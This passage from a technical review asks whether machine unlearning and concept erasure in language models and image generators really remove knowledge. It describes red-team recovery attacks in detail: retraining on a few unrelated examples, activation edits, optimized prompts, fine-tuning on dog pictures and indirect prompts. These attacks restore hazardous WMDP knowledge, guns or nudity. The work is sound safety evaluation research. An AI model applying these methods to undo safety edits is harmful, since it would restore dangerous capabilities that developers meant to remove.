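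A ratio of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-way questions right. If the original model scores 70%, a model with no knowledge would have a ratio of 36%. The unlearned model would score at least 62%, which is about 81% of the original's margin over chance. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge remained. Stronger unlearning did not remove it either. On the event dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining.

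The results were quite different for a fourth dataset of random birthdays for invented people, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. So the retraining taught the model little or nothing about the held-out birthdays, and gradient difference and training on wrong answers seem to have removed most of what it knew. A likely reason is that a short extra round of training changes a model superficially, in ways that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which test unlearning on invented facts that a model learned in extra training, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from the original training. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one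 dataset that the model had learned in extra training, so the difference could be specific to the birthdays.

They also checked whether the test finds knowledge known to be there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

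A low score after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Training on data without the answers

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, wanted to know whether unlearning hides hazardous knowledge any better than ordinary refusal training does. They compared three edited versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before any editing. One version had gone through RMU, one through NPO, and one through DPO, a common training method that here taught the model to refuse questions on the hazardous topics.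 The accuracies in percent were:

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Answers read from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Edited activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

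The last row reports training on ten examples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the hazardous material. Ten texts on other subjects can't teach the answers to more than a thousand specialist questions, yet this training restored 92% of what RMU had removed and 66% of what NPO had. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

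The activation edits require no training. They remove one direction from the activations at each layer, and because that direction is the same for every question, it can hardly contain the individual answers. The test requires access to the weights and, in its main form, to the original model for comparison. Few attackers who had the original model would bother with the unlearned one, but the result is still good evidence about what the RMU model's weights contain.

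Looking inside a model may not settle whether it has forgotten something, as the row on inner layers shows. Łucki and colleagues read answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers that were barely better than its ordinary answers, yet further training on ten examples restored nearly all of the lost capability.

NPO resisted recovery best in most of these tests, although it also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. Its scores of 45% to 53% may overstate the recovery. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A recovery attack could teach a model to use clues like this without restoring any knowledge of biology. RMU's scores above 60% are much harder to explain this way, as are Deeb and Roger's results on event dates, where every answer is a year.

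Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested recall without any answer choices. They made a Llama 2 model forget text about Harry Potter, then trained it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The retrained model could again name Hermione Granger as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. In a similar test on TOFU, they tried to recover the title of an invented author's book by retraining on data that never mentioned it. When the unlearning had been light, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing words in both experiments. Recovery became harder as the unlearning went deeper, and on TOFU more than 40 steps of relearning made it less successful. Nobody could guess the invented titles, so their recovery is convincing evidence that the weights still held them.

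Their results on hazardous knowledge are less clear. They trained unlearned models on general public information related to WMDP topics, checked that it did not contain the answers, and had GPT-4 score the models' free-text answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 5.92 before unlearning. NPO lowered this to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08. With gradient difference, the score fell to 1.09 and rose to 5.2 after relearning. However, unlearning had left the model writing broken text, and a judge will give a higher score to fluent, relevant prose even if the details are invented. Some of the rise could therefore come from repaired language. The difficulty is the same as with a judge that finds nothing, except that here the judge might exaggerate the recovery.

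To see why training on data without the answers can restore what a model unlearned, Hu and colleagues taught a model sequences of English names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". They unlearned the sequences until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on the parts of the sequences that ended with "Anthony", in which "Mark" never followed "Anthony". After 17 steps of this training, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests if the pair had appeared seven times in each original sequence, 23% if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning seems to have made each name less likely without removing the link between them.

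The relearning text also mattered a lot. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair in every test, English female names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the text relates to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic, and that breaking up the repetitive structure of the forget set makes unlearning faster and recovery weaker. If this is right, a developer who tests relearning only with texts on the same topic may miss the texts that would recover the most.

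### Comparing speed with a model that never learned

Deeb and Roger point out that without a baseline, nobody can say whether 50 steps is fast for an unlearned model to relearn a skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a baseline by training two language models of 100 million parameters each. The first learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The second learned only from the English, and is the retrained reference for removing Korean.

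They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both English and Korean text. The training loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predicted probabilities are. It fell almost to zero, so judged by outputs alone, the unlearning looked about as good as it can. For comparison, they trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded each model's fastest recovery.

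The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the reference, while the model that had started from random weights learned it at close to the reference's pace. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A judge could hardly have told the three models apart by their answers, which were nearly identical by design. The models differed in their weights, in ways that had little effect on the outputs until training resumed.

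This also suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs, and AI companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new models resisted relearning much better than the suppressed ones, and in some cases almost as well as models trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Their robustness depended on how well the unlearning had worked. For arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model maximally uncertain. The model distilled from RMU's output was also less robust.

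Distillation into a fresh model is expensive, since it means training the model again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (a completely new start). Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. On WMDP, with a larger model (Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters), it improved resistance to relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data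 as the original training. A company with more computing power might do better, but they didn't test that.

O'Brien and colleagues took the more direct approach of removing documents related to biological threats before training. They filtered the data automatically, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strong version of the filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents. The weaker version kept some of these in the last phase of training if a classifier judged them harmless. This classifier judges training data instead of outputs, but the model still learns from any harmful document it misses. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

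They then trained the models on biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than in earlier tests of resistance to relearning. The filtered models stayed substantially more resistant than the alternatives, while earlier methods had typically failed within several hundred steps. Each run still took only about 17 hours on two specialized graphics processors, which is not a large amount of computing for an attacker.

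The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual activations. Before any further training, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A developer who relied on the initial multiple-choice scores would therefore have chosen circuit breaking, even though training on unrelated text can undo it.

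Filtering also has weaknesses. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood further training together with a supplied passage. One of their activation attacks also raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions that hid the alternative answers. They suspect that the models had learned tricks for choosing between answers. If so, a model that has never learned a subject can appear to recover it on a multiple-choice test. Filtering also doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model and can't afford to retrain it from scratch.

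### Equal scores before relearning, unequal scores after

Xiao and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether accuracy after unlearning can stand in for accuracy after relearning. To find out why relearning works so quickly, they first recorded the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning moved the activations mainly along these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Unlearning changed the activations little along the many minor directions, and relearning reversed a smaller share of that change.

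They also derive this pattern mathematically, under the simplifying assumption that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $j$, the share of the unlearning that $k$ steps of relearning reverse is approximately

$$R_j \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_j^2 k},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it will have reversed only 3% along the second.

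Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method Xiao and colleagues propose, applies this idea by subtracting the average activation direction and the top few principal components before it calculates the unlearning loss. Moving activations in the directions that relearning can easily reverse then lowers the loss much less. MCU is added to other methods, and the best version combines it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain blocks of the network away from their original direction, and CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which filters widely shared directions out of each weight update.

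To test these methods, Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on 80% of the forgotten questions and testing on the other 20%. But the methods reached different accuracies after unlearning, which made the results after relearning hard to compare. So they saved a copy of each model after every pass through the unlearning data, relearned every copy separately, and compared copies that had started from nearly the same accuracy:

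| WMDP subject | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | The same with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | The same with MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The paired models also had almost the same loss on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a difference in general damage is unlikely to explain the gap.

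In the notation of surrogate endpoints, $Z$ is the unlearning method, $S$ is accuracy after unlearning, and $T$ is accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning. Prentice's capture condition requires that $T$ not depend on $Z$ once $S$ is known. For the cybersecurity models, $S$ is about 24% with or without MCU, but $T$ is 6.3 percentage points higher without it. The condition fails because $T$ still depends on $Z$ when $S$ is fixed.

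These two gaps would be weak evidence on their own. The held-out fifths of the 203- and 144-question sets have only about 41 and 29 questions, so the gaps amount to between two and three questions in cybersecurity and just over one in biology. The score uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which makes it less noisy than a count. However, Xiao and colleagues' full cybersecurity results include other methods that happened to end at almost the same accuracy after unlearning. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

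| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 24.7% | 49.2% | 64.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

Gradient ascent makes the forget texts less likely. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) searches for weights at which small changes have little effect on the training loss. Before relearning, all five models scored within 1.5 points of each other and close to the 25% expected from guessing. Afterwards their scores spanned 28.5 points, and the gradient ascent model was almost back at the original model's score. That gap is about 12 of the 41 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows the same condition failing even more clearly, because it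 held nearly the whole distribution of outputs fixed, including anything a judge could have measured on the same text.

The second table also complicates the case for MCU, since the version with SAM did better on cybersecurity, although the version with MCU did better on biology and event dates. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR achieved little on cybersecurity, so CIR accounts for much of the resistance. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components to remove partly by looking at accuracy after relearning, which tunes the method to the test. On biology, removing only two components gave 36.7% after relearning, worse than leaving MCU out, although settings from 4 to 32 gave between 24% and 27%. Results on two other model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, are mostly similar, but those comparisons lack the matching.

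The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU lowered MMLU by 0.4 points on cybersecurity, 0.6 on biology and 1.3 on event dates, a small drawback compared with having to distill a model or train one from scratch. However, its resistance to relearning has been tested much less heavily. The relearning on WMDP used 100 passes through the retraining share of a few hundred questions or fewer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack they consider stronger, which trains the model to imitate the original's activations. After this attack, the MCU model scored 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology.

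Xiao and colleagues' explanation gives a more specific reason for doubt. They say the minor directions resist relearning because they encode details specific to individual texts, so training on some facts doesn't restore the others. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail in a very similar situation, when a method hides each fact separately. The low score on held-out questions means that an attacker who has only some of the facts would face a real obstacle, but it doesn't show whether MCU removed the other facts or hid them one by one. A fairer test would train the MCU model on the held-out facts themselves and see whether it learns them any faster than a model that was never trained on them.

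## Do image generators recover concepts that detectors no longer find?

An edited image generator that never draws cats may still be able to. The edit might only steer the image elsewhere when the prompt contains "cat", or it might have damaged the model's ability to draw one. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (Lu et al., 2025) calls the first guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal. A detector that scans images from ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two cases, because it finds no cats in either.

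There is some reason to expect that image generators avoid an erased concept rather than lose the ability to draw it. Text enters Stable Diffusion through its cross-attention layers, which relate each part of the half-finished image to the words of the prompt. Many erasure methods change only these layers and leave the rest of the network's weights as they were.

To find out which has happened, a tester has to bring the model close to the concept without relying on its name. They could start from a half-finished picture of a cat, change the model's activations, train it on unrelated images, or describe a scene where a cat would normally appear. If cats come back, that suggests avoidance, provided the tester didn't supply the cat, since almost any generator could finish a cat picture with only a little noise on it. As with relearning in language models, the best control would be a model that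 never learned the concept, but training a large generator from scratch without cats is expensive.

### Adding a direction from the original model

Shi and colleagues call their test SAE-Audit. They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: four everyday objects, four painters' styles, three fictional characters, a sportswear logo and nudity. This gave 78 combinations of method and concept.

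Each concept has 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy sidewalk, and each pair is run with ten random seeds. For cats, a case enters the audit only if a detector finds a cat in the original model's image for the cat prompt, but none in its image for the dog prompt or in the edited model's image for the cat prompt.

In 21% of the 15,600 candidate cases, erasure failed outright, and the edited model still drew the concept as the original model had. The method SPEED had the worst results. After it was used to erase Van Gogh's style, the style still appeared in 92% of the cases where the original model had passed its checks. However, the cut-off for this check can be very lenient. For cats, it was a detector score of about 0.003 during development, whereas a recovered cat needs a score of 0.25, so some of the cat images counted in the 21% may not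 show a recognizable cat.

The failures left too few usable cases in 11 combinations. In the other 67, Shi and colleagues looked for what the edit had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For feature $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the average difference in its strength between cat prompts and dog prompts in the original model, $s_i$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $R_i$ the share of it that survives in the edited model, limited to between 0 and 1. Each feature gets the score

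$$V_i = \frac{|\mu_i|}{s_i}\,(1 - R_i).$$

If a feature has $\mu_i = 2$ and $s_i = 1$, and its average difference falls to 0.5 after the edit, then $R_i = 0.25$ and the feature scores 1.5. Features score high if they reliably separated cats from dogs before the edit and no longer do.

Shi and colleagues take the ten best features at each of three places in the network and combine their original differences $\mu_i$ into a vector $v$ for that place. While the edited model generates an image, they replace its activations $h$ there with

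$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

They add the same $v$ at every step, in every part of the image and for every prompt, without changing the prompt or the weights. They choose the strength $\lambda$ on one type of scene and test on another. As a control, they build a random direction by assigning the same values to other features chosen at random, and add it at the same strength. A combination counts as recovered if the cat direction brings back the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than the random direction and a paired statistical test also favors it.

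Here are some of the results, as the percentage of cases in which the detector found the concept again, with the random direction's percentage after the slash:

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 62 / 0 |
| Bicycle | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Nudity | 71 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 77 / 0 |
| Seurat's style | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
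| Spider-Man | 24 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Pikachu | 9 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Monet's style | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Of the 67 combinations, 40 recovered, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. These figures are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues ran each audit twice, with different rules for choosing the three places, and the table reports the better run. One rule alone recovered 22 combinations and the other recovered 37. Earlier test results also influenced some design choices, so Shi and colleagues call all the results exploratory.

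They then rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating images of six new types of scene. The cat direction succeeded in 7 of 48 cases and the random direction in none. They did not filter out cases that the original model couldn't draw, and the detector found a cat in only 21 of that model's 48 images. Even if all seven successes were among those 21, the success rate would be a third, far below the earlier 76%. The cat direction clearly has an effect, but 76% is a poor estimate of its size.

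Of the six methods, only ESD-u left the cross-attention layers unchanged and edited other parts of the network. Five of its 13 combinations recovered, compared with 35 of 54 for the other methods. This is roughly what we would expect if editing only the layers where text enters tends to produce avoidance, but one method is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Retained or supplied?

The cat direction comes from a model that can draw cats, so the recovered cats may come more from the direction than from anything the edited model retained. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the audit measures only how the edited model responds to the direction. In an early version of the audit, they added the direction to a model from which cats had been erased and prompted it for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 when they added a random direction.

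It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the vector is the same everywhere in the image and so can't specify where the ears go relative to the eyes. That layout has to come from the edited model. The model might still contain information about cats, or it might combine what it learned about drawing dogs and other animals with a push toward cats. Łucki and colleagues' activation edits on language models were easier to interpret because they restored the answers to many separate questions, whereas here there is only one concept to restore. Adding the same direction to a generator trained without cats would help distinguish the two possibilities, but the controls in SAE-Audit are random directions and directions for other concepts, all added to models that were originally trained on cats.

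We can learn more by comparing tests that supply different amounts of information. Two older attacks supply a lot. Concept Inversion, from 2024, uses reference pictures to train a new made-up word for the erased concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk optimizes a prompt until the edited model produces a target image. At the other extreme, a tester can rerun the same prompt with 24 different settings for the randomness in image generation and keep the best result, which supplies nothing about the concept. Shi and colleagues ran all of these on the 67 combinations. For SAE-Audit, these figures use the rule that recovered fewer:

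| Test | What it supplies | Average success | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | A fixed direction from the original model | 21% | 22 |
| Best of 24 settings | Nothing | 39% | 38 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The original model's image for the same case | 42% | 42 |
| Concept Inversion | 25 reference images | 66% | 56 |

The 24 retries are the best evidence here that edited models retained something. For cats erased with ESD-x, the retries produced a cat in all 19 cases, and since the tester had supplied nothing, the model must have kept the ability to draw one. For cats erased with UCE, the retries worked in only 8% of cases, while supplying the cat direction worked in 76%. The UCE result therefore depends on what the tester supplied, and we can't tell from it whether UCE destroyed the ability or only made it much harder to reach. Some of the 39% average may also be false alarms,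 since each of the 24 tries adds another chance of one.

Failed audits are also hard to interpret, because they rule out recovery only with the directions, places and strengths tested. SAE-Audit, Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk all failed to recover Monet's style. But a cruder direction, the average difference in activations between Monet prompts and neutral ones, made the detector find Monet in 88% of cases after ESD-u. Nudity was recovered after ESD-u in 8% of cases with one choice of places in the network and 48% with the other.

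### Fur without a cat

Only 47% of the original model's Monet images pass the Monet detector, compared with 88% of an edited model's. The higher rate is suspicious because the edited model is unlikely to have become better at imitating Monet than the original. Its images reproduced his brushwork but not his composition, and the detector evidently responds to brushwork.

Shi and colleagues found the same problem with other concepts. The bicycle prompts in the final test all described a person with a bicycle, but the direction that gave 100% recovery filled the picture with repeated bicycle frames. The same detector found a person in only 1% of these images, down from at least 99% for the original and edited models. For Seurat, who painted in small dots, they added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's possible labels. Recovery after ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, because most of the "Seurats"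 were just dotted pictures, while the original model's score fell only from 88% to 75%. Cases that fell short of the detector's threshold included cat fur filling the frame without a cat, a gloved hand in Spider-Man's pose, and trucks that had turned into box-shaped buildings.

Comparing against a random direction doesn't rule this out. It controls for the chance that any disturbance of the model will set off the detector, but only a direction related to the concept produces its textures, such as fur or bicycle frames. The audit counts the resulting difference between the two directions as recovery.

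Shi and colleagues also measured whether each image still resembled the edited model's version of the scene. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 passed this check, including all five Seurat combinations. Passing therefore doesn't establish that the concept itself is right.

Three raters looked at 80 images from the experiment on cats erased with UCE, 20 for each condition. They recognized a cat in 12 of the 20 images made with the cat direction, and 10 of those also matched the rest of the prompt. They recognized a cat in 2 of the 20 images made with the random direction and in 18 of the 20 from the original model. This suggests that much of the recovery is real for this concept and method.

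The detector may even have undercounted the recovered cats. In the 48 new scenes, it found cats in 44% of the original model's images and 15% of those made with the cat direction, whereas the raters found them in 90% and 60%, respectively. If the two sets of images are comparable, the detector missed about half of the original model's cats and three quarters of the recovered ones. Twenty images per condition are too few to rely on, but they suggest that a detector's sensitivity can fall for recovered images, as it can for edited ones. A recovery test scored by a detector can then miss a concept that has been recovered.

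### Training on four pictures of a dog

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures avoids the question of what the tester supplied. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, took models from which guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style had been erased and taught them to draw a particular dog from four reference images. They used several common methods of customizing a generator. With DreamBooth, 200 training steps changed the share of test prompts that produced the erased concept as follows:

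| Erasure method | Nudity before | Nudity after | Guns before | Guns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 2% | 24% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 8% | 10% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 26% | 30% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 0% | 14% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 0% | 6% |

An image generator treated with ESD to remove guns drew them in only 2% of its images. After it was fine-tuned on four pictures of a dog, a common way to customize open image generators, guns appeared in 24%. Pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so the model had almost certainly kept the ability to draw guns, and ESD had only steered it away from doing so.

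Prentice's capture condition fails in the nudity columns. Co-Erasing and SHACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, both start at 2%, so a developer who looked only at the detector would consider them equally good. After the same training, Co-Erasing rises to 30% and SHACE to 6%. The gap is larger with adversarially optimized prompts, where success rises from 12% to 77% for Co-Erasing and from 14% to 26% for SHACE.

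Li and colleagues count an image as nude if NudeNet detects any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, so some of the rise in nudity could come from clothed people with bare feet. The gun results don't have this problem, although they depend on CLIP as the classifier. Fine-tuning doesn't always revive a concept. Another customization method, Custom Diffusion, lowered ESD's nudity rate from 44% to 34%, and Van Gogh's style returned only slightly after DreamBooth in the models that had suppressed it well.

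SHACE is based on a theory about where to store an erasure. Li and colleagues measured which attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer, change least when the original model is fine-tuned on unrelated subjects. They found that after an erased model is fine-tuned, these stable heads' outputs end up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs do. On this theory, an erasure stored in the stable heads would be easy to undo, so SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the edit elsewhere.

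Protecting heads seems to help. Without protection, the same erasure procedure also starts at 0% for guns but rises to 34% after DreamBooth. However, protecting either 30 randomly chosen heads or the 30 *least* stable heads gave 4% after training, compared with 6% for SHACE. The choice of heads therefore made no visible difference to ordinary prompts, which is some evidence against the stability explanation. SHACE did better against optimized prompts, but most of that advantage was already there before the fine-tuning. Restricting the edit to fewer parameters may make it more durable for reasons that have little to do with stability.

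The gun result for SHACE stayed at 8% or below when Li and colleagues extended the training to 600 steps. They don't claim that it would stay that low after training on pictures of guns.

### Prompts that leave out the name

A user can also recover an erased concept by prompting for it indirectly, without changing the model. A generator given the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" will usually add a horse, and it may still do so after a developer has erased "horse". Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested 13 erasure methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They compared prompts that name the target with indirect prompts built from words that often accompany it in captions. They also prompted for similar concepts, such as a donkey when the target was a horse, to see whether the erasure had damaged them.

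These are the results for some of the methods, averaged over the targets (SAeUron's average leaves out castles):

| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Similar concepts still drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |
| SAeUron | 21.6% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
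| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8% |

Even the original model produces the target less often with indirect prompts, so indirect results should be compared with its indirect rate of 58.7%. SAeUron leaves 22% of the original rate when the prompt names the target but 47% when it doesn't. AdvUnlearn nearly passes the direct test, at 1.5%, but keeps about 15% of the original's indirect rate. SLD's 0.5% is no higher than we would expect from false alarms alone, which Wang and colleagues measured at 0.55% on labelled images. The averages also combine very different results for different targets. AdvUnlearn's indirect rate, for example, has a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

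Indirect recovery is good evidence of retained ability, because the word "jockey" contains no instructions for drawing a horse. It is also directly relevant to $T_{\text{prompt}}$, the endpoint that matters when users can only type. STEREO almost eliminates indirect recovery, but after it is applied, prompts for similar concepts succeed only 18% as often as before.

Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable because similar concepts share activations. They define the entanglement $\kappa$ of a target as the share of its region of activation space that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, and estimate it at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. Suppose that no prompt makes the edited model draw the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. Prompts that used to produce it every time must then have lost at least $1-\varepsilon$ in probability. If moving the activations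 by one unit can change that probability by at most $L$, they must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Activations that other concepts share with the target move too, which gives a lower bound on $\gamma$, the average movement for prompts about other concepts:

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

With the paper's estimate of $L \approx 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target's activations must move by at least 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts would then move by an average of at least 4.9 units for dogs and 1.5 for castles.

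The last step of this argument is doubtful. The entanglement $\kappa$ is a share of the *target's* region, but the proof requires the share of prompts about *other* concepts that fall inside that region. For the proof to hold for horses, where $\kappa = 0.81$, at least 81% of prompts about everything else, including cars and castles, would have to produce activations in the horse region. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It might be reasonable for donkeys and zebras, but not for an average over every other concept, so the theorem doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

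The measurements are more convincing. After STEREO, the success rate for similar concepts falls steadily as entanglement rises, from 32% of the original model's rate for castles to 2% for dogs. But some of the measured trade-off comes from asking a method to remove a category and keep its members, which no method could do. The similar concepts for dogs include puppies and labradors, and those for horses include mares and foals. A developer who wants no dogs at all should count it as a failure if the model can still generate labradors, but this benchmark counts losing them as damage.

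## Can the metrics tell models that know from models that never learned?

It is hard to check a metric on an unlearned model because nobody knows for certain what the model still contains. Researchers can instead train some models on the material and others without it, apply the metric to both groups, and see whether the scores separate them. The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen model that learned the material scores higher than a randomly chosen model that did not. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

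### Sixty models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics in this way. They used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with 20 authors to forget. Thirty models learned about those 20 authors in training and thirty did not.

A metric could pass such a test by responding to something other than the facts, such as the question-and-answer format, so Dorna and colleagues varied the training data. Of the models that learned the facts, ten trained on the original questions and answers, ten on paraphrased answers, and ten on encyclopedia-style biographies. Of the models that never learned them, ten trained only on the other 180 authors, ten also trained on the forget questions with wrong answers, and ten also trained on biographies of real celebrities. Each group of ten covered five learning rates and two training lengths.

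Besides ROUGE, the word-overlap score, the metrics included Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct answer and to a similar wrong one. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Extraction Strength measures how much of the correct answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If 5 tokens out of 20 are enough, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Membership inference uses the model's confidence to estimate whether a text was in its training data. None of the 12 metrics uses a language model as a judge. ROUGE comes closest, since it scores text written by the model being tested.

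Dorna and colleagues also wanted to know whether a metric's verdict on an *edited* model would hold up. They made about 400 unlearned models with eight methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that had lost at most 20% of their general usefulness and that the metric classified as unlearned, using the cut-off that best separated the two groups of 30. They then trained these models, and a retrained reference for comparison, on the forget set for one epoch (one pass through the data). Let $m$ be the metric's score before this training and $m'$ its score afterwards, with higher scores for more apparent knowledge. Robustness to relearning is

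$$R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ref}} - m_{\text{ref}}}{m'_{Z} - m_{Z}},\; 1\right),$$

where $Z$ marks the unlearned model. If the reference's score rises by 0.10 and the unlearned model's by 0.25, then $R = 0.4$, which suggests that the unlearned model had kept knowledge that the metric failed to detect.

The other stress test rounds the weights to four bits, after which any rise in the score is suspicious:

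$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_Z}{m'_Z},\; 1\right).$$

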